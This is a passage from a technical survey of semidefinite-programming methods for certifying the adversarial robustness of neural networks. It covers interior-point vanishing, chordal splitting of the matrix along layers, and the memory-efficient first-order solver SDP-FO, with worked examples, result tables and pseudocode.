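where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class. The minimum picks out the most dangerous class. In the relaxation, each $\beta_j$ adds a row to the matrix, with the constraint $P[\beta_j^2]=P[\beta_j]$. Before solving, one can drop any wrong class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another wrong class.

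On the CIFAR-100 network, the merged program took 2,091 seconds per image on average, whereas solving a separate program for each class took 92,776 seconds on the single image tested. Results on MNIST, which has ten classes, were mixed. On the network with 200 neurons per layer, the merged program certified 71 of 100 images in 5,054 seconds each, and the separate programs certified 56 in 12,184 seconds each. With 100 neurons per layer, the merged program took longer than the separate programs and certified only 25 of 96 images, compared with their 41.

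Merging the separate programs makes the relaxation looser if the constraints on the network stay the same. The ReLU equations hold only on average over the classes in the mixture, so an error in a state that favours one class can cancel an error in a state that favours another. The time saved lets the verifier add more product constraints, which can tighten the bound again. On the wider network, the merged program used 60% of the product constraints and the separate programs used 10%.

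### Cheap intermediate bounds

The computation required also loosens the final bound, which in deep networks depends on the intermediate bounds. Getting the tightest intermediate bounds would mean solving two semidefinite programs for each neuron after the first hidden layer, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit.

For the 2018 network, that means 300 extra programs per image, on matrices with 985 or 1,085 rows. If the nine margin programs take 25 minutes, the extra ones would take about 10 hours. A network with nine layers of 100 neurons needs 1,600 extra programs. Chiu and colleagues conclude that this takes too much computation, which leaves interval arithmetic and bound propagation.

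We can see what this loses by adding a third neuron to the two-neuron network,

$$y=\max(0,\;z_1+z_2-2.5) .$$

The true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is 2, so $y$ is always zero. The semidefinite bound of 2.414 is tight enough to prove that $y$ is zero, and a verifier that computed it first could delete the neuron. Interval arithmetic only shows that the neuron's input lies between $-2.5$ and 1.5, so the neuron stays in the program.

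The final semidefinite program contains the whole network, but with crude intermediate bounds it still allows $y$ to be positive. Take $\vec x_1=(0,1)$, $\vec x_2=(0,0)$ and $\vec z_1=\vec z_2=(0.5,\,0.5)$, with $\vec e=(1,0)$. These vectors satisfy all the first-layer constraints, including $0\le z_i\le2$. The third neuron receives $(-1.5,\,1)$ and can output $(0.151,\,0.5)$, so $P[y]=0.151$.

### Why solvers need an interior

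The path $XS=\mu I$ exists only if the program is strictly feasible, meaning that some allowed matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

A 2×2 example shows what goes wrong. Let the matrix have diagonal entries 1 and $s\ge0$ and an unknown off-diagonal entry $p$, and minimise $2p$. The dual bound is $y_1+s\,y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are negative and $y_1y_2\ge1$. The best choice for positive $s$ is

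$$y_1=-\sqrt s,\qquad y_2=-\frac1{\sqrt s} .$$

If $s=10^{-10}$, the multipliers are $-0.00001$ and $-100{,}000$, which differ by a factor of ten billion. If $s=0$, then $p$ must be zero and the true minimum is 0, but no dual point attains it. The multipliers $(-\delta,-1/\delta)$ give the bound $-\delta$, so the second multiplier grows without limit in magnitude as the bound approaches 0. Each of these bounds is still a valid proof, but a solver that stops only when the gap closes may fail.

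Ueda and colleagues found that the interior of the feasible set shrinks as networks get deeper, which they called interior-point vanishing. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, MNIST images reduced to 5×5 pixels, and 512-bit arithmetic. For each verification problem, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can take. The average was about $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers, $8\times10^{-8}$ with six and $4\times10^{-9}$ with eight. The solver finished 98% of the instances with up to eight layers, 18% with ten, 2% with twelve and none with sixteen.

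With ten or more layers, the computed averages were slightly negative. The true value can't be negative, because every real run of the network gives an allowed matrix, so the numerical error was larger than the quantity being measured. The interior may therefore be extremely thin rather than empty, but an ordinary solver struggles in both cases.

### Where the interior goes

Ueda and colleagues give two explanations. The first concerns neurons that never activate. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the interval constraint forces $P[z^2]=0$. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue, so the program has no interior. They delete the neurons that α-CROWN proves inactive and argue that the inactive neurons it misses still cause the same problem. But a missed neuron has a positive upper bound in the program, and the relaxation can let it take positive values,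 as it does with $y$ in the previous example.

A version of the argument does hold for neurons that can barely activate. The smallest eigenvalue is at most the smallest diagonal entry, and an upper bound $u$ on a neuron's output limits its diagonal entry $P[z^2]$ to at most $u^2$. A neuron with $u=0.001$ therefore limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most one millionth. Deeper networks have more neurons, so at least one is more likely to have such a small bound.

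Their second explanation is a theorem. For a neuron in layer $k$ with bias $b$ and weights $w$,

$$\lambda_{\min}(P)\le(1+T_{k-1})\big(b^2+\lVert w\rVert_2^2\big),$$

where $T_{k-1}$ is their limit on the sum of squares in the previous layer. This matters only if some neuron has very small weights. For the two-neuron network the limit is 6, which is useless because the diagonal entry $P[1]=1$ already gives a limit of 1. The factor $1+T_{k-1}$ also tends to grow with depth, so the theorem explains little of the decline.

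Some formulations have no interior. DeepSDP imposes both $z=a$ and its square for every always-active neuron, which forces the average of $(z-a)^2$ to be zero. This average equals $v^\top Pv$ for a non-zero vector $v$, so $P$ has a zero eigenvalue at any depth. The squared layer equations in Brown and colleagues' exact formulation have the same effect. Substituting the equation into the rest of the program and deleting the row fixes the problem. Facial reduction generalizes this idea, but Ueda and colleagues did not test it because finding the right reduction requires solving further semidefinite programs, which can be unstable themselves.

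### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues tested five changes to the program:

- allowing each ReLU equation to be off by up to 0.01;
- replacing the ReLU by a looser region based on the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs;
- rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix by the neurons' upper bounds;
- rescaling the weights so that no neuron has very small ones;
- removing the bounds on the hidden layers.

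They ran these on full-size MNIST images with a standard double-precision solver, again with 20 neurons per layer. Each depth had 50 programs, and a program counted as solved if the gap fell below $10^{-6}$. Almost all the versions solved every program for networks with up to six layers. The table shows the results for deeper networks and includes a second baseline, Batten and colleagues' program, which splits the matrix and adds the triangle's upper edge.

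| Layers | 2018 program | Batten and colleagues | Leaky ReLU | Either rescaling | ReLU tolerance | Bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 82% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The 2018 program failed on 144 of the 350 problems, or 41%. Removing the bounds recovered 127 of these and the ReLU tolerance recovered 95, but the tolerance loosened the resulting bound much more. The other three remedies left more problems unsolved than the 2018 program did. Rescaling can't create an interior, because rescaling a matrix's rows and columns doesn't remove a zero eigenvalue.

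It is less clear why removing the bounds works so well. In the tests with small images, removing them raised the average smallest eigenvalue at eight layers only from about $4\times10^{-9}$ to $1.6\times10^{-8}$, and at ten layers the value was still below $10^{-9}$. A thin interior alone therefore doesn't explain the failures.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that the missing interior, rather than the cost, may be why semidefinite verifiers are not widely used. Their evidence for wider networks is weak. They tested only one, with nine layers of 100 neurons, on a single image, and the computed value was $-1.8\times10^{-4}$, which is again impossible for an exact calculation. On a network of the same shape, Boyer and colleagues used Mosek to solve the program from Batten and colleagues and certified 41 of 96 images, so nine layers did not prevent useful bounds.

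Ueda and colleagues avoided Mosek because it tolerates small constraint violations and slightly negative eigenvalues. A proof requires the dual matrix $S$ to be positive semidefinite. If its smallest eigenvalue is $-\delta$ and the trace of $P$ is at most $T$, lowering the bound by $\delta T$ makes it valid. Intermediate bounds provide such a $T$, because a neuron bounded by $u$ adds at most $u^2$ to the trace. These bounds are therefore useful even when the program leaves them out.

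## Splitting the matrix along the layers

An interior-point step takes cubic time, so several small matrices need much less computation than one large one. A ReLU constraint uses only products within a layer or between neighbouring layers. In a network with ten layers of 100 units, counting the input as a layer, the lifted matrix has 1,001 rows and 501,501 distinct entries, and 360,000 of these are products of values from layers that aren't neighbours. These products matter only because the whole matrix has to be positive semidefinite, since they don't appear in the objective or any other constraint.

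### Filling in the missing entries

A solver can leave these entries out if there are always values for them that make the whole matrix positive semidefinite. The matrix has a graph with one vertex per row, and an edge joins two vertices if the program uses the entry in the row of one and the column of the other. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, which is an edge between two vertices that aren't next to each other in the cycle.

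Grone and colleagues proved in 1984 that, for a chordal graph, one can fill in the missing entries and get a positive semidefinite matrix exactly when the submatrix on every maximal clique is positive semidefinite. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, give a small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&?\\1&\tfrac12&1\\?&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

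The two 2×2 blocks on the diagonal are positive semidefinite, so the missing entry can be filled in to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite. The value 2 works, but 0 does not.

The vector picture shows why the theorem holds for two overlapping blocks. Each block is a table of dot products between its own set of vectors. The vectors for the shared rows have the same lengths and angles in both sets, so we can rotate one set until they coincide. All the vectors then lie in one space, and their dot products give the missing entries.

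This gluing works along a chain but can fail around a ring, where the last block has to match at both ends. In the two-neuron network, the constraints use the products of each input with each hidden value, but not $x_1x_2$ or $z_1z_2$, so the graph contains the ring $x_1,z_1,x_2,z_2$ without a chord. If we impose positive semidefiniteness only on the four blocks $\{1,x_i,z_j\}$, the bound on the output rises from 2.414 to $\tfrac32\sqrt3\approx2.598$, which is too weak to prove that the output stays below 2.5. At that optimum, the first neuron's blocks require $P[x_1x_2]=0.5$, but the second neuron's blocks require $-0.5$. Adding $x_1x_2$ as a chord leaves two cliques, $\{1,x_1,x_2,z_1\}$ and $\{1,x_1,x_2,z_2\}$, and the bound returns to 2.414.

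The dual theorem, which Agler and colleagues proved in 1988, concerns positive semidefinite matrices that are zero wherever the graph has no edge. If the graph is chordal, any such matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each of which is non-zero only on one maximal clique. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&\tfrac12&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&\tfrac12&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

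The leftover squares in an S-procedure proof can therefore be written so that each uses variables from only one clique. The proof of the 2.414 bound has this form, because each of its squares contains $z_1$ or $z_2$ but not both.

### One matrix per pair of neighbouring layers

To split a whole network, treat each layer as a group and join all the variables in neighbouring layers. The layers then form a chain, with the constant 1 joined to everything. This graph is chordal, and each maximal clique consists of two neighbouring layers and the constant. Batten and colleagues therefore replace $P$ with one matrix $P_k$ for each pair of layers, indexed by $(1,x^k,x^{k+1})$, and require

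$$P_k\succeq0,\qquad P_k[x^{k+1}]=P_{k+1}[x^{k+1}],\qquad P_k[x^{k+1}(x^{k+1})^\top]=P_{k+1}[x^{k+1}(x^{k+1})^\top].$$

The equations make neighbouring matrices agree on the layer they share. By the completion theorem, the optimum is the same as with the single matrix.

For the network with ten layers of 100 units, nine matrices of side 201 replace one of side 1,001. The sum of the cubes of the sides falls by a factor of about 14, from 1 billion to 73 million. For the MNIST network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the blocks have sides 985, 301 and 151, compared with 1,135 for the full matrix, so the sum of the cubes falls by only a third. Splitting along the layers can't make the largest block any smaller because every neuron in the first hidden layer depends on all 784 inputs.

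### The cost of tying the blocks together

Splitting adds equations, because neighbouring blocks have to agree on the entries they share. In the network with ten layers, each pair of neighbouring blocks shares 100 values and the constant, which gives 5,151 distinct entries. The eight overlaps therefore need 41,208 equations, while the unsplit program has about 3,600 constraints. After splitting, the solver's linear system is sparse, because constraints on distant blocks don't interact, but each overlap still contributes a dense part with 5,151 rows. The cubes of these eight row counts add up to 1.1 trillion, compared with 47 billion for the unsplit system, so full splitting can make the solver slower.

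Zheng and colleagues call this the main drawback of the approach. One remedy is to merge some neighbouring blocks, which removes their overlap equations without changing the optimum. Batten and colleagues used an existing routine, SparseCoLO, to balance block size against the number of equations.

Another remedy is to drop some of the equations, which gives a valid but looser bound. Batten and colleagues also tested FastSDP, which keeps only the equations $P_k[x^{k+1}]=P_{k+1}[x^{k+1}]$. The number of equations then grows linearly with the number of neurons instead of quadratically. Neighbouring blocks must still have the same average value for each neuron, but the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them can differ.

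Adding the neuron $y=\max(0,\,z_1+z_2-2.5)$ to the two-neuron network shows the loss. Its true output is always 0. With intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, the linear program allows $y$ to reach 1.125. FastSDP allows $\tfrac38(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.905$. Its block for the first layer limits the average of $z_1+z_2$ to 2.414, but its block for $y$ allows longer vectors for $z_1$ and $z_2$ than the first layer does. With all the overlap equations, the vector $\vec z_1+\vec z_2$ has length at most $1+\sqrt2$ in both blocks, and $y$ can't exceed 0.583.

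### What the layer-based program verified

Batten and colleagues tested their full program, LayerSDP, on the first 100 MNIST test images. They added the triangle's upper edge, took intermediate bounds from a symbolic method, and solved the programs with Mosek on a desktop computer. The table gives the share of images each method verified and the solver time per image. The times for the 2018 program of Raghunathan and colleagues are averages over three images on the same computer.

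| Network | Linear | FastSDP | LayerSDP | Seconds, 2018 program | Seconds, FastSDP | Seconds, LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers 200-100-50, PGD-trained | 65% | 72% | 91% | 3,974 | 81 | 160 |
| One hidden layer, linear relaxation | 79% | – | 80% | 2,453 | – | 12 |
| One hidden layer, gradient penalty | 35% | – | 84% | 17,726 | – | 3,392 |
| Six layers, 100 neurons each | 21% | 24% | 75% | 2,456 | 31 | 545 |
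| Nine layers, 100 neurons each | 18% | 18% | 35% | 2,386 | 39 | 470 |
| Six layers, 200 neurons each | 30% | 33% | 92% | 16,030 | 89 | 2,133 |
| Nine layers, 200 neurons each | 27% | 27% | 42% | 19,698 | 131 | 1,874 |

On the six- and nine-layer networks, FastSDP verified at most three percentage points more than the linear program, while LayerSDP verified 15 to 62 points more. Most of the semidefinite relaxation's advantage on these networks therefore depends on the equations that require neighbouring blocks to have the same values for the products within their shared layer. These are also the computationally demanding equations.

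The speed-ups come from deleting neurons as well as from splitting, because Batten and colleagues also remove every neuron that the intermediate bounds prove inactive. On the two networks with a single hidden layer, which have only one block and so nothing to split, LayerSDP was about 200 times and five times faster than the 2018 program. Deletion probably explains the difference, since training with the linear relaxation left few unstable neurons and training with the gradient penalty left many. On the six- and nine-layer networks, where splitting does apply, the combined speed-up was between 4.5 and 10.5 times.

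On another network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, splitting only reduces the side of the largest matrix from 913 to 849, which lowers the cubic work by about a fifth. Deleting neurons must therefore account for most of the hundredfold speed-up on this network, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to sparsity and Batten and colleagues attribute to splitting and deleting neurons together.

### Sparse forms of DeepSDP

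DeepSDP, the S-procedure version of the relaxation, requires one large matrix to be negative semidefinite. The entries of this matrix that link non-neighbouring layers are zero, except possibly those linking the input and the last hidden layer, so the dual theorem applies. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, used this to split the matrix and reported a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy. According to Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, that version handles only properties of the output.

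A property that contains products of inputs and outputs links the first layer to the last, which turns the chain of layers into a ring. An example is a limit on $\lVert f(x)-x\rVert_2$, the distance a simulated system moves in one step. Xue and colleagues restore chordality by joining the last hidden layer to all the others, so each block contains two neighbouring layers, the last hidden layer and the constant. For the network with ten layers of 100 units, this gives eight $301 \times 301$ blocks. Xue and colleagues prove that the resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, is equivalent to DeepSDP.

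The example bound, $\lVert f(x)\rVert_2\le\kappa\lVert x\rVert_2$, doesn't need this. Its square contains no product of an input with a hidden value, so the layers still form a chain.

Their faster version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, keeps the first block whole, which preserves the link between the input and the last hidden layer. It splits each later block again by setting the entries between the last hidden layer and the block's other two layers to zero. Their definition also splits the final block, but that would cut the link between the last two hidden layers, so that block has to stay whole. Any proof found this way is valid. They conjecture that the extra splitting loses no accuracy, and they saw no loss in their experiments. If the property doesn't mix inputs with outputs, Agler's theorem already guarantees no loss, because every pair of neighbouring layers still has a block. Their speed tests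 used such a property, a bound on one output coordinate. The conjecture remains open for properties that do mix inputs with outputs.

Xue and colleagues tested very deep, narrow networks. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons to simulate 0.05 seconds of a cart balancing a pole, then chained up to 30 copies together. With 30 copies, the network has 120 hidden layers and the matrix has side 4,805, while almost all blocks in Chordal-DeepSDP-2 have side 81 or less. On a smaller network with ten neurons per layer, both split programs were much faster than DeepSDP.

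On the network with 40 neurons per layer, DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory after three steps, on a server with 692 GB. Converting DeepSDP to its dual before passing it to Mosek made it more than ten times faster in many cases. The converted version outperformed Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the deeper networks and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on the shallower ones, but Chordal-DeepSDP-2 still scaled best with depth.

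Xue and colleagues were surprised by the effect of dualising and suspect that Mosek's internal heuristics cause it. The number of equations is another plausible cause. If the solver writes the matrix condition as one equation per distinct entry, three steps give 117,855 equations, and the dense linear system alone takes 111 GB. The dual form needs roughly one equation per multiplier. Part of the speed-up from splitting may therefore have come from avoiding an inefficient formulation.

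### Which constraints keep the blocks small

Adding a constraint leaves the blocks unchanged if all the products in that constraint lie inside one block. Xue and colleagues prove this for DeepSDP with any quadratic constraint on two neighbouring layers.

| Constraint | Layers it links | Effect on the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate bounds | One | None |
| Triangle's upper edge | Two neighbours | None |
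| Products of bounds on neighbouring layers | Two neighbours | None |
| Slope constraint between neurons in one layer | Two neighbours | None |
| Slope constraint between neurons in distant layers | Up to four | Joins distant blocks |
| Every product of non-negative variables is non-negative | All | One full matrix |
| Property that multiplies inputs by outputs | First and last | Last hidden layer joins every block |

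This is why the product cuts that Lan and colleagues add step by step fit inside the layer-based program. Adjacent-layer constraints can also be essential. When Xue and colleagues bounded $\lVert f(x)\rVert_2/\lVert x\rVert_2$ for the cart network, the ReLU constraints alone gave no finite bound. Adding interval bounds on the neurons gave limits of about 2.5 to 2.8.

Losing the slope constraints between distant layers is more serious, because these pair constraints tightened DeepSDP in tests by Fazlyab and colleagues. Xue and colleagues leave out all pair constraints and cite a counterexample to their validity. The constraints are valid for a single run of a network, but they can fail when the variables are differences between two runs, as in Lipschitz estimation. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (2022) applies the same kind of splitting to Lipschitz estimation, with a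 sparsity parameter that trades accuracy for speed.

The doubly non-negative relaxation loses its sparsity because it requires every entry of the lifted matrix to be non-negative. Requiring this only of the entries inside the blocks keeps the blocks small, but it may loosen the bound, because the completion theorem doesn't guarantee that the filled-in entries are non-negative.

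## First-order solvers that work through network passes

Splitting the matrix along the layers helps little when the input is large. A small colour photograph gives the network 3,072 inputs, and even a modest convolutional network adds about 10,000 hidden values. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) solves the relaxation without storing the matrix. Its first-order method, SDP-FO, follows gradients and never solves a linear system. It only needs to multiply the dual matrix by vectors, which it does by running the vectors through the network's layers.

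### From the Lagrangian to one eigenvalue

The method maximises a function $\phi(x)$ of all the network's values $x$, for instance the wrong score minus the right one. As in the S-procedure, it adds quantities that are non-negative on every real run, each with a non-negative multiplier:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=\phi(x)&+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\lambda^a_k\cdot x^k+\lambda^b_k\cdot(x^k-a^k)+\lambda^c_k\cdot\big(x^k\odot(a^k-x^k)\big)\Big]\\
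&+\sum_{k=0}^{L}\lambda^d_k\cdot\big((x^k-l^k)\odot(u^k-x^k)\big),\qquad a^k=W^kx^{k-1}+b^k .
\end{aligned}$$

On a real run $\mathcal L\ge\phi$, so the largest value of $\mathcal L$ over any set that contains all real runs is a valid upper bound. (The paper prints the added terms with the opposite signs, which suit a minimisation.) The Lagrangian is quadratic in $x$,

$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=c(\lambda)+g(\lambda)^\top x+\tfrac12x^\top H(\lambda)x ,$$

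and the multipliers enter $c$, $g$ and $H$ linearly.

If $x$ could be any vector, the maximum would be infinite whenever $\mathcal L$ curved upwards in some direction. The multipliers would have to keep a large matrix semidefinite at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Intermediate bounds avoid this. Dathathri and colleagues use them to rescale every variable to $[-1,1]$, so no diagonal entry of the lifted matrix exceeds 1. With a multiplier $\tfrac12\kappa_i$ for each of these $N+1$ limits, where $N$ is the number of inputs and hidden values, the dual becomes

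$$\min_{\lambda,\kappa\ge0}\;c(\lambda)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^N\kappa_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda)\succeq0,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&g^\top\\g&H\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now take any non-negative $\lambda$ and $\kappa$, and let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda)$. If $\mu$ is negative, adding $|\mu|$ to every $\kappa_i$ raises all the eigenvalues by $|\mu|$ and makes the matrix positive semidefinite. The repaired point is feasible, and its bound is

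$$f(\lambda,\kappa)=c(\lambda)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^N\big(\kappa_i-\min(\mu,0)\big).$$

The semidefinite condition is now a penalty on one eigenvalue, and the only remaining constraints are that $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are non-negative. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the minimum of $f$ equals the optimum of the 2018 relaxation with the same intermediate bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues' earlier certificate for one hidden layer also minimised an eigenvalue.

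In the two-neuron network, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[0,2]$, so we write $z_i=1+s_i$. Put a weight $\lambda$ on each ReLU equation and leave out the other constraints. At $\lambda=0$, the choice $\kappa=(2,0,0,1,1)$ gives a bound of 4, the same as interval arithmetic. The solver always starts at such a point. At $\lambda=\tfrac12$, $c=1$ and, in the order $(1,x_1,x_2,s_1,s_2)$,

$$\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M=\begin{pmatrix}\kappa_0&-1&0&0&0\\-1&\kappa_1&0&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&0&\kappa_2&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&\kappa_3+1&0\\0&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&\kappa_4+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

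Suppose the solver has reached $\kappa=(0.75,\,1.15,\,0.15,\,0,\,0)$. Without the penalty, the formula gives 2.025, which is not guaranteed to be a valid bound because the smallest eigenvalue is $-0.25$. The penalty adds $\tfrac12\cdot5\cdot0.25=0.625$, giving a valid bound of 2.65. At $\kappa=(1,1.5,0.5,0,0)$, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound is 2.5. Changing $\lambda$ to $1/\sqrt2$ and adjusting $\kappa$ gives 2.414, the optimum of the Shor relaxation.

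### Eigenvectors from network passes

To improve the bound, the solver needs the rate at which $f$ changes with the multipliers. Let $v$ be a unit eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, so that $\mu=v^\top(\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda))v$. By Danskin's theorem, the solver can hold $v$ fixed while differentiating this expression. The result is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at points where $f$ has a kink. Dividing $v$ by its first entry gives a candidate state of the network on which the current proof fails, and the subgradient step tends to raise the multipliers of the constraints that this state violates.

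Lanczos iteration finds $v$ approximately. It starts from some vector, multiplies it by the matrix again and again, and takes the best approximate eigenvector among all the combinations of the vectors it has produced. Dathathri and colleagues used 200 multiplications per step. Most of the work in each one is the product $Hv$, whose part for layer $k$ (before rescaling) is

$$(Hv)_k=\lambda^c_k\odot W^kv_{k-1}+(W^{k+1})^\top(\lambda^c_{k+1}\odot v_{k+1})-2(\lambda^c_k+\lambda^d_k)\odot v_k .$$

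The first term passes $v_{k-1}$ forward through layer $k$, and the second passes $v_{k+1}$ backward through layer $k+1$, as in training. Automatic differentiation computes both from code that evaluates $\mathcal L$, so there is no need to derive $H$ by hand. For a convolutional layer, multiplication by $W^k$ is an ordinary convolution, which graphics processors compute quickly. One product takes about as long as two forward and backward passes.

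Each pass holds one number per activation, so memory grows linearly with the number of activations. Lanczos iteration also stores the vectors it produces. With 10,000 activations and 200 vectors, that is 2 million numbers, compared with 50 million distinct entries in the lifted matrix. For a network of this size, an interior-point solver needs about 13 GB if its linear system has one row per constraint. Dathathri and colleagues estimate about 10 petabytes, which applies only if every matrix entry is a separate unknown.

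The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
Input: network, objective φ, set of inputs
1. Compute bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on all activations by bound propagation,
   and rescale every variable to [-1, 1].
2. Set λ = 0, g = gradient of φ, κ = (Σ|g_i|, |g_1|, ..., |g_N|).
3. Repeat T times:
     a. Define A(v) = κ ⊙ v − M(λ)v, computed by network passes.
     b. Find a unit vector v that nearly minimises vᵀA(v) (Lanczos).
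     c. With v fixed, differentiate
          f = c(λ) + ½ Σ_i (κ_i − min(0, vᵀA(v))).
     d. Take a gradient step in λ and κ to reduce f.
     e. Replace negative entries of λ and κ by 0.
4. For the best λ and κ, compute the smallest eigenvalue μ of
   diag(κ) − M(λ) by a full eigendecomposition.
5. Return c(λ) + ½ Σ_i (κ_i − min(0, μ)).
```

The published pseudocode leaves out the factor ½, which would make the bound looser but keep it valid.

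Because $f$ is convex, any suitably shrinking step size leads to the optimum in theory, but in practice the different kinds of multipliers need very different step sizes. On one fully connected network, the derivatives for the ReLU equations were around 1,000, while the final multipliers were around 0.01. Dathathri and colleagues therefore used optimisers that adapt the step size for each variable, and reduced it tenfold for these multipliers. The entries $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$ aren't necessary, since the multipliers $\lambda^d$ cover the same limits, but they smooth the early steps. Without them, if the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is positive, it adds $N+1$ times half its value to $f$.

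### Which side the error falls on

Like any dual bound, $f$ is valid before the solver converges, but computing it requires the smallest eigenvalue or a lower bound on it. Lanczos iteration gives a number above the smallest eigenvalue, because its estimate is $v^\top A(v)$ for some unit vector $v$, and the smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of that expression over all unit vectors. Using this estimate makes the penalty too small.

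A simple example is maximising a number $x$ over $[-1,1]$, with $\kappa=(0.5,0.5)$. The matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal and $-1$ off it, so its smallest eigenvalue is $-0.5$ and the repaired bound is exactly 1. If Lanczos iteration stopped at $v=(0.8,0.6)$, it would give an eigenvalue estimate of $-0.46$ and an invalid bound of 0.96, below the true maximum of 1.

In a large network, the sum multiplies this error by $\tfrac12(N+1)$. For one convolutional network with about 10,000 activations, Dathathri and colleagues found that the Lanczos and exact bounds differed by 0.14 on average, which corresponds to an eigenvalue error of about 0.00003. This difference is about a quarter of the average gap of 0.60 between the verified bound and the best attack, enough to change the verdict on some images.

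For this reason, all their reported figures use a full eigendecomposition from the numerical library SciPy. It took about 5 minutes on this network, where one run of Lanczos iteration took 0.1 seconds, and 2 hours on the autoencoder they tested. It also needs the whole matrix, which takes about 800 MB in double precision for 10,000 rows, so the final check uses more than the linear memory of the search. For networks too large even for one decomposition, they suggest using known error bounds for Lanczos iteration from a random start, which would give a certificate that holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

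The full decomposition still uses floating-point arithmetic, and the paper doesn't discuss rounding error. By standard theory, the computed eigenvalues are exact for a slightly different matrix. A cautious estimate of the error is the rounding unit times the number of rows times the largest absolute eigenvalue. With 10,000 rows and a largest absolute eigenvalue of 1, double precision gives an error of about $10^{-12}$, which shifts the bound by less than $10^{-8}$. Single precision gives 0.0006, which could shift the bound by 3. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but a strict proof in single precision would need more care. Rounding also affects the intermediate bounds and the entries of the matrix. A verifier could account for all these errors by bounding them and adding the total to the result.

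An earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues uses a similar Lagrangian and also gets its gradients from network passes, but it avoids computing eigenvalues by replacing the semidefinite condition with diagonal dominance. Each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This guarantees that the matrix is positive semidefinite, and checking it only takes sums. On the two-neuron network, the replacement does not make the condition stricter, because the columns of the weight matrix are perpendicular. For a random layer with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and weights of $\pm1$, the absolute row sums of $W^\top W$ are about 890 and its largest eigenvalue is about 400, so the input multipliers have to be more than twice as large as the semidefinite condition requires.

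Programming errors can also invalidate a proof. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports that auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation library, marked some inputs as verified despite known adversarial examples, although the underlying method is sound.

### What the method verified in 2020

Dathathri and colleagues tested networks that had not been trained for verifiability. The two main convolutional designs were CNN-A, with about 10,000 activations, and CNN-B, with about 20,000. "Adv" networks were trained on PGD attacks, and "Mix" networks were trained with equal weight on attacked and ordinary images. The radii are for ℓ∞ balls, and the photographs come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Most rows use 500 test images, but the last uses 100 for the semidefinite program and 1,000 for the linear program.

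| Network | Radius | PGD limit | Linear | Interior-point, 2018 | SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hidden layers 200-100-50, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 82% | 91.0% |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, ordinary training | 0.05 | 46.6% | 1.8% | – | 28.0% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | – | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | – | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | – | 32.8% |
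| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 8/255 | 30.6% | 3.8% | – | 18.0% |

The third and fourth rows are the paper's headline results, verified accuracy rising from 1% to 88% and from 6% to 40%.

In the first row, the gain over 2018 comes from the intermediate bounds. With plain interval arithmetic, SDP-FO verified 83.0% of images, about as many as the interior-point solver. With bounds from CROWN, a bound-propagation method, it verified 91.2%. The solver lost little accuracy. On ten images, its bounds were on average 0.10 looser than the exact optimum of the relaxation, while that optimum was 0.80 away from the value reached by the best attack.

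Solving took up to 15 minutes per instance for fully connected networks and 3 hours for convolutional ones, on one P100 GPU. The CIFAR-10 runs took 150,000 gradient steps. The semidefinite bounds loosened as networks grew. Verified accuracy was 31 percentage points below the PGD limit on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 13 on CNN-A-Mix, and in preliminary tests the gap widened further with size. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that linear memory use alone would not let the method scale to much larger networks.

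### A quadratic property of an autoencoder

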